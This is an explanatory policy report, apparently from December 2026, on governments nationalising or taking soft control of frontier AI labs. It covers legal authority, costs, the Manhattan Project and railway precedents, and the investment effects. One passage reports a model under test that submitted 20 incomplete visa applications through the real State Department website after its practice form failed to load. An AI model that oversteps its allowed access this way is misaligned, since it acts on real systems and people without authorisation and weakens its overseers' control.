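# Nationalising AI development: effects at home, on allies and rivals, and on international stability

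## What nationalising AI means and how far governments have gone

Nationalisation means that a state takes a private business, or a whole industry, into public ownership. Governments have done this to railways, coal mines, oil fields and banks, with or without compensating shareholders. In AI policy, the word also covers the many ways a government can gain final authority over an AI system while the company that built it stays privately owned. The debate is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and the few companies and institutes that build them, known as frontier labs. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

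As of December 2026, no government has fully nationalised its leading AI companies. But the United States has moved some way towards control by other means, much of it in 2026.

Under hard nationalisation, the usual sense of the term, the state takes ownership of AI companies or moves their work into a state body. Under soft nationalisation, the companies stay private, but the state gains a large say over their models, customers and security. A single national project merges all of a country's frontier AI development into one programme under government direction. A government could create one through hard nationalisation, by buying the labs and merging them, or through soft nationalisation, by leaving them privately owned and joining them by contract.

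*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses "US National Project" more narrowly, for a scenario in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development everywhere. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. A government could instead merge its labs to slow them down, and some of the disagreement over national projects probably comes from people picturing different ones.

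### Why ownership and control can come apart

A share in a company is a claim on its profits and a vote on who sits on its board. Control over a frontier model means deciding who holds a copy, who may use it, when it goes on sale and which uses the developer forbids. A government can acquire any of these powers without owning shares, and owning shares may not give it any of them. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel but gained very little say in the company, because it took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most questions.

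For some purposes, having a copy of a model matters more to a government than owning shares in the company that built it. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding the weights controls the capability on its own terms, because no vendor can withdraw it by changing its policy or going bankrupt. The paper draws the slightly odd conclusion that open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, suit a state's need for control better than closed ones do. The argument holds for a model that already exists, but the government's copy stays as it was on the day it was received, and running it at scale takes a great many chips. Holding the weights also gives the state no control over the next model, because the people who know how to train it still work for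 the company.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay in the Cairo Review, the American University in Cairo's foreign-policy journal, goes further and treats ownership as almost a distraction from the question of who decides when a frontier model is ready for the public. The developer, the government and the cloud company whose machines run the model all have some claim to that decision. Including cloud companies is useful because labs often train and run their models in data centres owned by others, so private control was already divided before any government asked for a share of it.

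### How a state gains control, step by step

The Cairo Review describes government control of AI as escalating in stages, from getting information about models, to setting conditions on their release, to military and intelligence integration, and finally to ownership. Each stage lets officials decide something they could not decide before.

Information helps a government choose which models to examine and prepare for what is coming, but gives it no power to stop anything. The clearest example is President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and disclose large clusters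 of chips. Donald Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025. The government still received some of the information because OpenAI and Anthropic, and later Google, Microsoft and xAI, agreed to voluntary evaluations by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department announced the three later additions on a web page but soon took it down, a small sign that the arrangement was unsettled.

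By setting conditions on release, officials can decide, in place of the company, when a model is released, which customers may have it, whether the developer must check who those customers are, and whether the weights may leave its servers. The American government imposed such a condition in June 2026, when it had Anthropic cut off foreign access to two models, including Fable 5, which the company considered ready for use. According to the Cairo Review, the people involved improvised the procedure.

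Military and intelligence integration gives the state a say in what a model is for. Agencies run it on classified networks, pay for versions the public never sees, and may claim priority on chips and electricity. According to reports in early June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic-intelligence service, was using Anthropic's most capable model, Mythos, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic engineers worked inside the agency to help, according to the Cairo Review. Such arrangements make the lab and the agency depend on each other. The lab gains a customer it can hardly refuse, and the agency comes to rely on a product whose terms of use the lab writes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 arose from this reliance on terms set by the lab.

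Ownership also lets a government appoint directors, decide where profits go and decide whether the company trains another model, but only if the government holds a controlling stake. The Intel purchase is the nearest American example, and it falls well short of control. In early June 2026 Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, but a full takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust law and the constitution that would be hard to resolve quickly, according to the Cairo Review. China has even less need of shares, because it steers its labs through licences, computing capacity and state contracts.

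The steps are ordered by logic more than by date. American agencies were running frontier models on classified networks before anyone in government had a procedure for reviewing a model's release. A government can also start one step before finishing another.

The Cairo Review expects Washington to take ownership only if lesser steps fail or a crisis strikes. Its four possible triggers are a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Mythos arguably crossed such a threshold because it could find flaws in software. The government responded with a voluntary testing scheme and a restriction on access, but did not take ownership of the company. This is only one case, but it fits the view that the American state takes ownership as a last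 resort.

### From the Manhattan Project to a government AGI project

Most discussion of nationalising AI draws on one precedent, the Manhattan Project, in which the United States, with British and Canadian help, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took charge in 1942 and put General Leslie Groves in command. The project cost about two billion dollars and employed around 130,000 people at its peak. Workers enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, while physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the following month. Private organisations did much of the work, but the state owned the plants, the materials and the weapons. DuPont built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar,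 and the University of California managed Los Alamos. In 1947 the government transferred what it owned to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

One weakness of the comparison with AI is that in 1942 there was hardly any private atomic industry to take over. The government paid for nearly everything and was the only customer. Fortune's AI editor, whom Slashdot quotes in *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, points out that the government also largely funded and directed the space race and early AI research. Today's frontier labs were built with private capital and sell to the public. A government that wanted its own Manhattan Project for AI would have to buy, commandeer or contract with an existing industry.

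*Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Aschenbrenner argued that labs would reach AGI around 2027 and then use it for AI research, speeding up progress until it produced superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Superintelligence would give a country an overwhelming military advantage. He thought the national-security state would step in because no start-up could protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and no elected government would leave it under a chief executive's control.

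Aschenbrenner expected something like defence contracting rather than a government seizure of the companies. Labs, cloud companies and the state would form a joint venture, and the core research team would move to a secure site. In this report's terms, that is a single national project built on soft nationalisation. The forecast window does not open until January 2027. National-security officials have become involved, much as Aschenbrenner expected, but the labs have not merged.

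The idea reached Congress a few months later, in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put it first among its recommendations. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, and is not bound by its advice. The commission asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Here too, the plan was milder than its name and did not include a takeover. The commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, plus the Pentagon's top priority rating for AI-related goods, which lets government orders go ahead of other orders.

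By 2026 the heads of AI companies were discussing nationalisation in public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but added that this did not look very likely on the current trajectory. At about the same time, a developer on X asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would compel it to hand an AGI to the Defense Department. Mulligan answered no: "We control which models we deploy". That may well be correct about OpenAI's contracts, but in June it stopped being true of deployment in general. In Congress, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review reads as a sign of contingency planning more than an immediate plan.

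### Where the United States stands in December 2026

An executive order from June and a task force from October define the American position. Neither gives the government ownership of anything, and both rely, at least formally, on cooperation.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, complaining of "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and other figures in the technology industry.

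Under the order, the director of the NSA decides which models count as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials. The decision is based on a classified benchmark of cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not obviously qualify. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. This early release is meant to let defenders of banks, hospitals and power grids patch their systems early.

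The text ties the 30 days to the release to trusted partners, although news reports often described them as a review before public release. Trusted partners may get access well before the public, so the government's head start over ordinary users could be longer than a month. It could also be shorter, because 30 days is a maximum.

The scheme is voluntary. The order states that it should not be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the order as encouraging early access without requiring it. One commentator in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* thinks the scheme is voluntary because existing national-security statutes offer "no obvious basis" for forcing a lab to submit a model. That may be true of testing, but the power to demand a model for inspection is separate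 from the power to restrict who receives it, and the June cut-off came in the same month as the order.

Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), points out that an intelligence agency makes the designation, not a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This matters in practice because classified tests are hard for outsiders to check, and so far the government has disclosed little about the process. In early August, many of its details remained confidential (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). An official said that month that the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*), but in September the White House still had not released it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" AI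 models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around big launches. If that is accurate, a lab that declined would risk its relationship with its largest regulator and one of its larger customers, even if the order makes participation voluntary. The essay aptly calls this arrangement "state access without formal state control".

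The October measure follows the same pattern. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The name matches an instruction that federal agencies write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Trump promised that the task force would consult widely, including with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations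 (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The Force's first case began in October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when that copy failed to load, it found the real form on the department's website. The department processed none of the applications and said that nobody had compromised its systems (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The Force responded by telling all AI developers that they must disclose such incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm.

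At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and assigned Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, to build a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and other failures. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, which is to cover threats to computer systems and essential services, biological and other dual-use dangers, and what the Force calls "model control and accountability". The leaders warned labs that they would not tolerate late notification. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to the White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Trump has called the September accord "morally binding", and for now the reporting demand also seems to be only morally binding. The next day NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published guidance on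 handling incidents, which is also voluntary.

The latest development points to incentives more than force. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that by mid-November the task force was urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. This is fairly thin evidence, since it comes from a news item on a software vendor's site. In exchange for some leniency, labs would give the government information that it has no clear way to compel. The charter gives the task force 120 days, which end around 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology.

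### The reasons for nationalising

Supporters of state control give four main reasons, and the reasons do not all call for the same kind of control.

The most common argument for nationalising AI is security. Frontier models may help attackers break into computer systems or build biological weapons, and a foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic conceded the principle behind state control when it released Mythos only to selected organisations, because it was admitting that some models are too consequential to sell like ordinary products. The episode supports the opposite conclusion nearly as well, since a private company recognised the danger and restricted its own product without being nationalised.

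The safety argument for nationalising AI is that labs racing one another have a reason to skimp on testing, while a single programme could impose the same safeguards on everyone and stop if something looked wrong. Barnett and Scher list centralised safeguards among the advantages of a US National Project, but they still rate its risk of losing control of the AI as high, the same as for a world of lightly regulated private labs. Their project is racing other countries, so the state is under the same pressure to hurry that the companies were. The safety case for a merger is much stronger if the project's purpose allows it to go slowly.

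Armed forces that rely on a model want assured access to it, and they do not want a supplier to veto a lawful operation. Contracts, priority orders or a copy of the weights could each meet much of these needs without a change of ownership.

Another reason is public benefit. If AI does a large share of the work that people now do for wages, the profits could collect in a few companies, and public ownership is one way to spread them. Alex Karp, who runs the defence-software company Palantir, gave a blunter, political version of this argument in early 2026, when he warned the industry that it was inviting nationalisation if people believed it would both take white-collar jobs and refuse to help the military. Of the four reasons, this is the only one that ownership itself does much to address, though a government could instead tax the companies without taking their shares.

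At home, state control changes who pays for AI and who collects the returns, how freely researchers can publish and change jobs, how well model weights are guarded and models are tested, and how much power a president or an agency holds over everybody else. Abroad, a government that decides who may use a model also decides which foreigners lose access, which gives allies a reason to build or buy their own. Barnett and Scher judge, without measurements, that a US National Project would carry a lower risk of misuse by criminals and terrorists than lightly regulated labs, but a higher risk of war and of a lasting authoritarian order. The Cairo Review argues that the greatest danger comes from measures well short of such a project, because Washington and Beijing could each mistake the other's soft nationalisation for a military programme and tighten control over their own labs in response.

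## Who pays, and what public ownership does to investment

The US government can lawfully take over an AI company if Congress authorises it and the Treasury pays the owners a fair price. At early-December prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $3.45 trillion, roughly half of what the federal government spends in a year. The main proposals of 2026 are all designed to avoid that cost, through a tax payable in shares, a gift from the companies, or a purchase after the companies' value has collapsed.

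### What American law allows

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment permits the government to take private property for public use but requires it to pay "just compensation". Courts read "public use" broadly and usually set compensation at fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the day of the taking. The owners cannot refuse, and the government's pressing need for the property does not entitle them to a higher price.

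A listed company can be valued at its stock market price, but the valuation depends heavily on the day chosen. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 on 19 November. They traded at roughly $82 on 24 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026), and at about $121 on 3 December, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). Between those last two dates, the price of buying all of Anthropic, including every share it may yet have to issue, rose by about $700 billion.

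When an order restricts a company without taking anything from it, courts follow a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, *Penn Central v. New York City*, and weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected, and the character of the government's action. Owners usually lose these cases. An administration therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer soft nationalisation, since it would have to pay to buy a lab but would probably owe nothing for only dictating who may use the lab's models.

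The president needs legal authority as well as money for a takeover. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the commerce secretary, to seize and run most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no particular statute. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1947 Congress had considered a power to seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act, let the president take property under certain conditions, but Truman had not met them. The government told the court that the act's procedure was too slow.

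Later courts have mostly followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest with Congress's authorisation, doubtful where Congress had been silent, and weakest against Congress's will. Congress has passed no law about seizing AI labs, so the president's power to seize one might be doubtful. But Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and a court could read that as a refusal.

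The act's remaining powers are useful, but none lets the government take shares in a company without the owner's consent. The president can make a company accept paid government orders and fill them before others. The president can also lend to companies, promise to buy their output, and collect information from industry, as Biden did in 2023. Lawyers disagree about whether an order can force a company to supply something it does not already sell. That question became urgent in early 2026, when officials threatened to use the act against Anthropic.

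### The railways, 1917 to 1920

The federal takeover of the railways in the First World War had a statute and a payment scheme. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways in December 1917, under a 1916 law on wartime transport, because the competing lines had been unable to clear the traffic heading for the Atlantic ports. He put William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, in charge.

The shareholders kept their shares, and under the Federal Control Act of March 1918 the government paid each railway a yearly rent equal to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. It also promised to return the lines in good repair within 21 months of a peace treaty. McAdoo later asked for five more years of federal control, and the rail unions wanted permanent public ownership, but Congress agreed to neither. The owners got their railways back on 1 March 1920. Running them had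 cost the Treasury more than a billion dollars, because wages and other costs rose faster than fares and freight rates.

So a takeover can be temporary, and a government can pay for control without buying the company. But the railways' rent formula would make no sense for an AI lab. Anthropic lost more than $8 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), so a rent based on past income would be zero. The railways had years of steady earnings to average, whereas investors value Anthropic for the profits they expect. Congress would have to invent another formula, and the owners would fight over it in court.

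The government would also find it harder to return a lab than it did the railways, whose track and locomotives last for decades. If it controlled a lab for 26 months, as it did the railways, the lab's models would be several generations old, many of its researchers might have left, and the government could still have copies of the weights.

### What the two labs would cost

OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Published figures for Anthropic differ. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, values it at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at the same closing price. The lower figure probably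 excludes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. A government buying everybody out would have to pay for those shares too, so the fuller count is the better guide. Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion on that count on 3 December, according to ABC Bourse.

The comparisons below use federal spending in fiscal 2025, except for research and development. The $200 billion figure for research and development comes from *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders.

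| Purchase | Price | Federal spending for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | 2.5 times NASA's budget (about $25 billion) |
| 5% of Anthropic | $110 billion | Just over half of research and development ($200 billion) |
| 50% of OpenAI | $625 billion | Slightly less than Medicaid (about $670 billion) |
| 50% of Anthropic | $1.1 trillion | Slightly more than net interest on the debt (about $970 billion) |
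| 100% of OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | 1.4 times defence (about $900 billion) |
| 100% of Anthropic | $2.2 trillion | 1.4 times Social Security (about $1.6 trillion) |

Investors paid these prices for small stakes, and a buyer of a whole company usually pays more. On paper the government would be no poorer, since it would own shares worth what it had paid. But if it borrowed the full $3.45 trillion at 4%, it would owe $138 billion a year in interest, and neither lab pays a dividend to offset it.

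The new owner would also have to pay for compute, the chips and data centres that labs use to train and run models. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If that spending quadrupled again, it would reach about $160 billion a year, not far below all federal spending on research and development.

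OpenAI's compute bill is harder to isolate. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion. That implies costs of about $84 billion a year, of which compute is presumably a large part. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) puts the cash shortfall at $45 billion for 2026 and another $40 billion for 2027. The Treasury would have to cover that shortfall if private investors stopped.

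Anthropic is in much better shape. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter, and its operating loss was about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's, according to EconoTimes, so its customers nearly cover its costs. But they may not keep doing so. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that the company's obligations to its cloud suppliers are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. In September those obligations stood at $518 billion over the next decade, according to PYMNTS's report on the company's share prospectus, and Anthropic must pay most of that whether or not it uses the capacity. OpenAI has more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to Deutscher. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI's forecast of its total compute bill rose from about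 $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July.

A government that bought both OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore take on nearly $1.2 trillion of commitments to suppliers on top of the purchase price. It would still have to rent most of Anthropic's computing capacity from the big cloud companies, though OpenAI more often buys its chips and servers.

### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has the most ambitious plan. In early June he presented the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If a company with 100 shares paid by issuing another 100 to the fund, its existing owners would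 own half the company instead of all of it, and the Treasury would spend nothing.

Critics call this a taking without compensation. *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the law professor Ilya Somin, who thinks that calling the transfer a tax does not change what it is. The label may matter more than Somin allows, because the Supreme Court said in *Koontz v. St. Johns River* (2013) that taxes are not takings, although older rulings leave room to strike down a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation. The bill could also fail if courts consider the levy a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. That would be unworkable for a tax on a handful of companies. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court left open how far Congress can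 tax wealth that has not yet been turned into income. Congress has not passed the bill, and if it does not do so before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again.

Trump wants a softer arrangement. On 5 June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", and said he had spoken to all the companies. The talks centred on firms handing over shares voluntarily, and the returns might go to households as dividends (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed the idea the same day, so the president's own allies are divided. By early December the government had announced no stake in OpenAI or Anthropic.

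OpenAI's offer is the most specific version of this. The company had floated giving the government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2 July 2026). The talks were at an early stage and could extend to 5% stakes in other developers. OpenAI had first raised the idea with the White House more than a year earlier. The plan may need an act of Congress, and paying dividends to households almost certainly would, because money federal agencies receive generally goes to the Treasury and only Congress can decide how to spend it.

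Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued in August that private labs may never earn a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and differ little from one another. They propose that if investors give up on OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should take the companies over and split them. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centres would become a regulated utility, like a water or power company. Investors and executives would be paid nothing extra, and researchers would receive civil-service pay.

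Their condition has not been met so far. Three months after the essay, investors bought about $93.5 billion of Anthropic shares in the largest stock-market flotation ever, and a group of technology companies bought another $26 billion. OpenAI, with its much larger losses, is closer to the situation they describe, but it was still raising money in November.

### What Washington already owns

A stake in an AI lab would be unusual mainly for its size. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026) counted 41 companies with government stakes on 1 December and reported that Trump had raised the idea of investing in the chipmaker Nvidia. The exact number is uncertain because no agency publishes an official list (Ehsan, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, 2026). Outsiders keep their own lists, such as the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership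 Dashboard* (2026).

*Washington's Growing Portfolio*, a Council on Foreign Relations tracker (Hillman, 2026), lists 37 deals worth $27.6 billion that the government had announced by the end of July. The Commerce Department made most of them. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth more than twice as much as all 37 deals combined, and a 5% stake in Nvidia, at its November value of $3.6 trillion, would be worth more than six times as much.

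The US government acquired its Intel shares by converting $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised, so it needed no new appropriation. The frontier labs have no grants of that size to convert, so a public stake in them would have to come from a gift, a tax or a vote in Congress. Huddleston and DeHaven add that the existing deals have gone ahead without a statute that clearly authorises them across government.

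The Intel stake shows that the size of a government's holding is a poor guide to the power that comes with it. At US Steel, the US government has a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. The terms of a 5% stake in OpenAI would therefore matter more than the percentage. A single golden share with a veto over model releases would give officials more control than a much larger ordinary holding.

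### Would the public make money?

The recent rise in the companies' value strengthens the supporters' case. On Deutscher's figures, 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic were together worth about $91 billion in July. In early December they were worth $172.5 billion. A gift of those shares in July would have nearly doubled in value, though some dilution would have reduced the gain as the companies issued new shares.

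The sums per household are modest. Divided among some 133 million American households, $172.5 billion comes to about $1,300 each, paid once and only if the government sells. If the labs one day paid a yearly dividend of 2%, the 5% stakes would bring each household about $26 a year at current values, and Sanders's 50% stakes about $260. These dividends would need to grow enormously to replace anybody's wages. The case for the fund is that the companies' value might well grow that much if AI takes over much of the work people are paid for, so the fund would pay most when people most need the money. The government already benefits from the labs' success without owning shares, because it collects 21% of their taxable profit in corporation tax.

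Lichtenberg calls a stake in companies that lose tens of billions a year "a bailout in a blazer". That is unfair to OpenAI's offer as reported, since the company would give shares away and get no public money in return. The objection applies better to what might happen next, because lenders and suppliers may assume that the government will not let a company it partly owns fail, and offer it easier terms than its finances justify. Investors made the same assumption about the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for decades, even though the government owned no shares in them, and the Treasury had to put about $190 billion into them after 2008.

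A government that buys a company during a collapse can make money, but the record is mixed. The US government took nearly 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008 and made about $23 billion. It lost about $11 billion on General Motors. AIG's largest shareholder sued over the terms, and in 2015 a judge found that the government had acted illegally but awarded nothing, because the shares would have been worthless without the rescue. An appeals court later threw the claim out. The owners of a failing AI lab would probably do no better if they sued.

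Bankruptcy would also help with the $1.2 trillion of commitments, which Schneier and Sanders do not discuss. A bankrupt company can cancel many of its contracts, leaving suppliers with damages claims they may never collect in full. So the cheap purchase would shift some of the losses onto cloud companies, chipmakers and their lenders. The government might also get less than it hoped for, because the best researchers could refuse civil-service pay and go to Google.

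### What it would do to investors and competitors

The labs need outside money more than most companies do. In 2026 investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March and $11 billion in November, and bought about $119.5 billion of Anthropic shares. These deals alone total more than $250 billion, which exceeds the federal research and development portfolio. If public ownership deterred half of investment on this scale, Congress would have to find more than $125 billion a year or accept slower progress.

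A one-time tax discourages new investment only if investors doubt that it will be the last, and they would have good reason to. After losing half a company, they would demand a much higher return before funding another. A small voluntary stake is less alarming, particularly if the company offers it before being asked.

Anthropic's flotation is the nearest thing to a test of whether the prospect of public ownership deters investors. By November they knew about Sanders's bill, Trump's interest and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, yet the flotation still raised more money than any before it. Its initial valuation was lower than the company had hoped, but there were plenty of other reasons for that, including a fall in technology stocks. So talk of public ownership did not stop investment. The flotation is much weaker evidence of how investors would react to an actual transfer of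 half the shares, which few buyers can have thought likely.

Huddleston and DeHaven worry more about competition between companies. Officials might be lenient with a company whose shares the public owns, or buy its products over a rival's, and newer firms would have to compete with a company the government favours. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, also a free-market group, objects similarly in *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (2026) to a state that is regulator, customer and shareholder at once.

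The size of this conflict depends on the government's stake. Suppose a safety rule would cut Anthropic's market value by a tenth, or $220 billion. A government with 5% of the shares would lose $11 billion by issuing the rule, and one with 50% would lose $110 billion. If a public fund held the shares and paid dividends to households, millions of voters would also have a reason to object. Tax revenue already creates some of the same pressure, but a shareholding makes the loss immediate and visible. OpenAI's plan might lead to equal 5% stakes in the large labs, which would reduce favouritism among them but not favouritism towards them over start-ups.

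An independent fund with non-voting shares would help. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue through a public fund since the 1970s and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. But Sanders wants voting shares so that the public can block harmful decisions. A government that mainly wants the money should take non-voting shares or just raise taxes. One that wants to stop dangerous releases can regulate them, without tying its own income to the companies it may have to stop.

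The people who design the fund will eventually hand control of it to others. Progressives are already considering how they might use Trump's stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to Mueller (2026) in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*. Investors therefore have to price in the next administration's aims as well as this one's.

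### Foreign shareholders

Some of the labs' owners are foreign. SoftBank of Japan is among OpenAI's largest investors, and state funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. EconoTimes reports that TSMC Partners, an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, joined six American companies in buying $26 billion of shares alongside Anthropic's flotation.

In a straightforward purchase, foreign shareholders would have much the same rights as Americans. *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) concerned a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts the government had requisitioned in 1917. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Amendment entitles citizens of friendly countries to just compensation too. Shareholders from a country at war with the United States would have no such assurance.

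Investment treaties could give some foreign investors a second route to compensation. They typically allow a state to expropriate foreign investors only for a public purpose, without discrimination, and with prompt payment at fair market value. Many let the investor take the state to an international tribunal, which can award money but would not normally return the company. The United States has agreed to such terms in trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea, but has no such arrangements with Japan, Qatar, Taiwan or China. Singapore's fund could therefore bring a claim, but SoftBank could do so only if it held its shares through a company in a treaty country.

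The treaty may offer little protection even to Singapore. Both agreements exempt measures that a government considers necessary for its essential security, and the Korean one requires tribunals to accept that defence whenever a government invokes it. National security is the most likely justification for taking over an AI lab. As of 2025, no foreign investor had won a treaty case against the United States.

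Sanders's tax would be even harder to challenge this way because, under the agreements, a claim that a tax is an expropriation goes first to the two countries' tax authorities, who can jointly block it. If American courts upheld the tax, a foreign fund could lose half its holding and have no other legal recourse. Funds that took this risk seriously would pay less for the labs' shares now, years before any takeover.

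## How state control changes the speed and openness of research

Frontier labs are valuable mainly for the models they have yet to build, so a government that took them over would want their research to continue at least as fast. Merging them would probably slow the work for several months, while staff moved, engineers reconciled incompatible systems and officials ran security checks. Over the next year or two, pooled chips and shared methods could put the merged project ahead of where any single lab would have been. The damage from secrecy and lost competition would come later, and much of it would fall on companies and universities outside the project. Nobody has tried such a merger, so this sequence is an inference from the labs' finances and older state programmes.

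### What a single project could speed up

The simplest gain from merging labs is more compute for each training run. If three labs of equal size merged, one run could use three times as many chips. But Anthropic's spending on compute is quadrupling every year, and a lab growing at that rate triples its compute in nine or ten months. The merger would save less time than that, because the labs' chips sit in separate data centres and come from several makers, and engineers would have to rewrite software to use them together. The saving would also happen only once, and the project would then have to keep buying chips.

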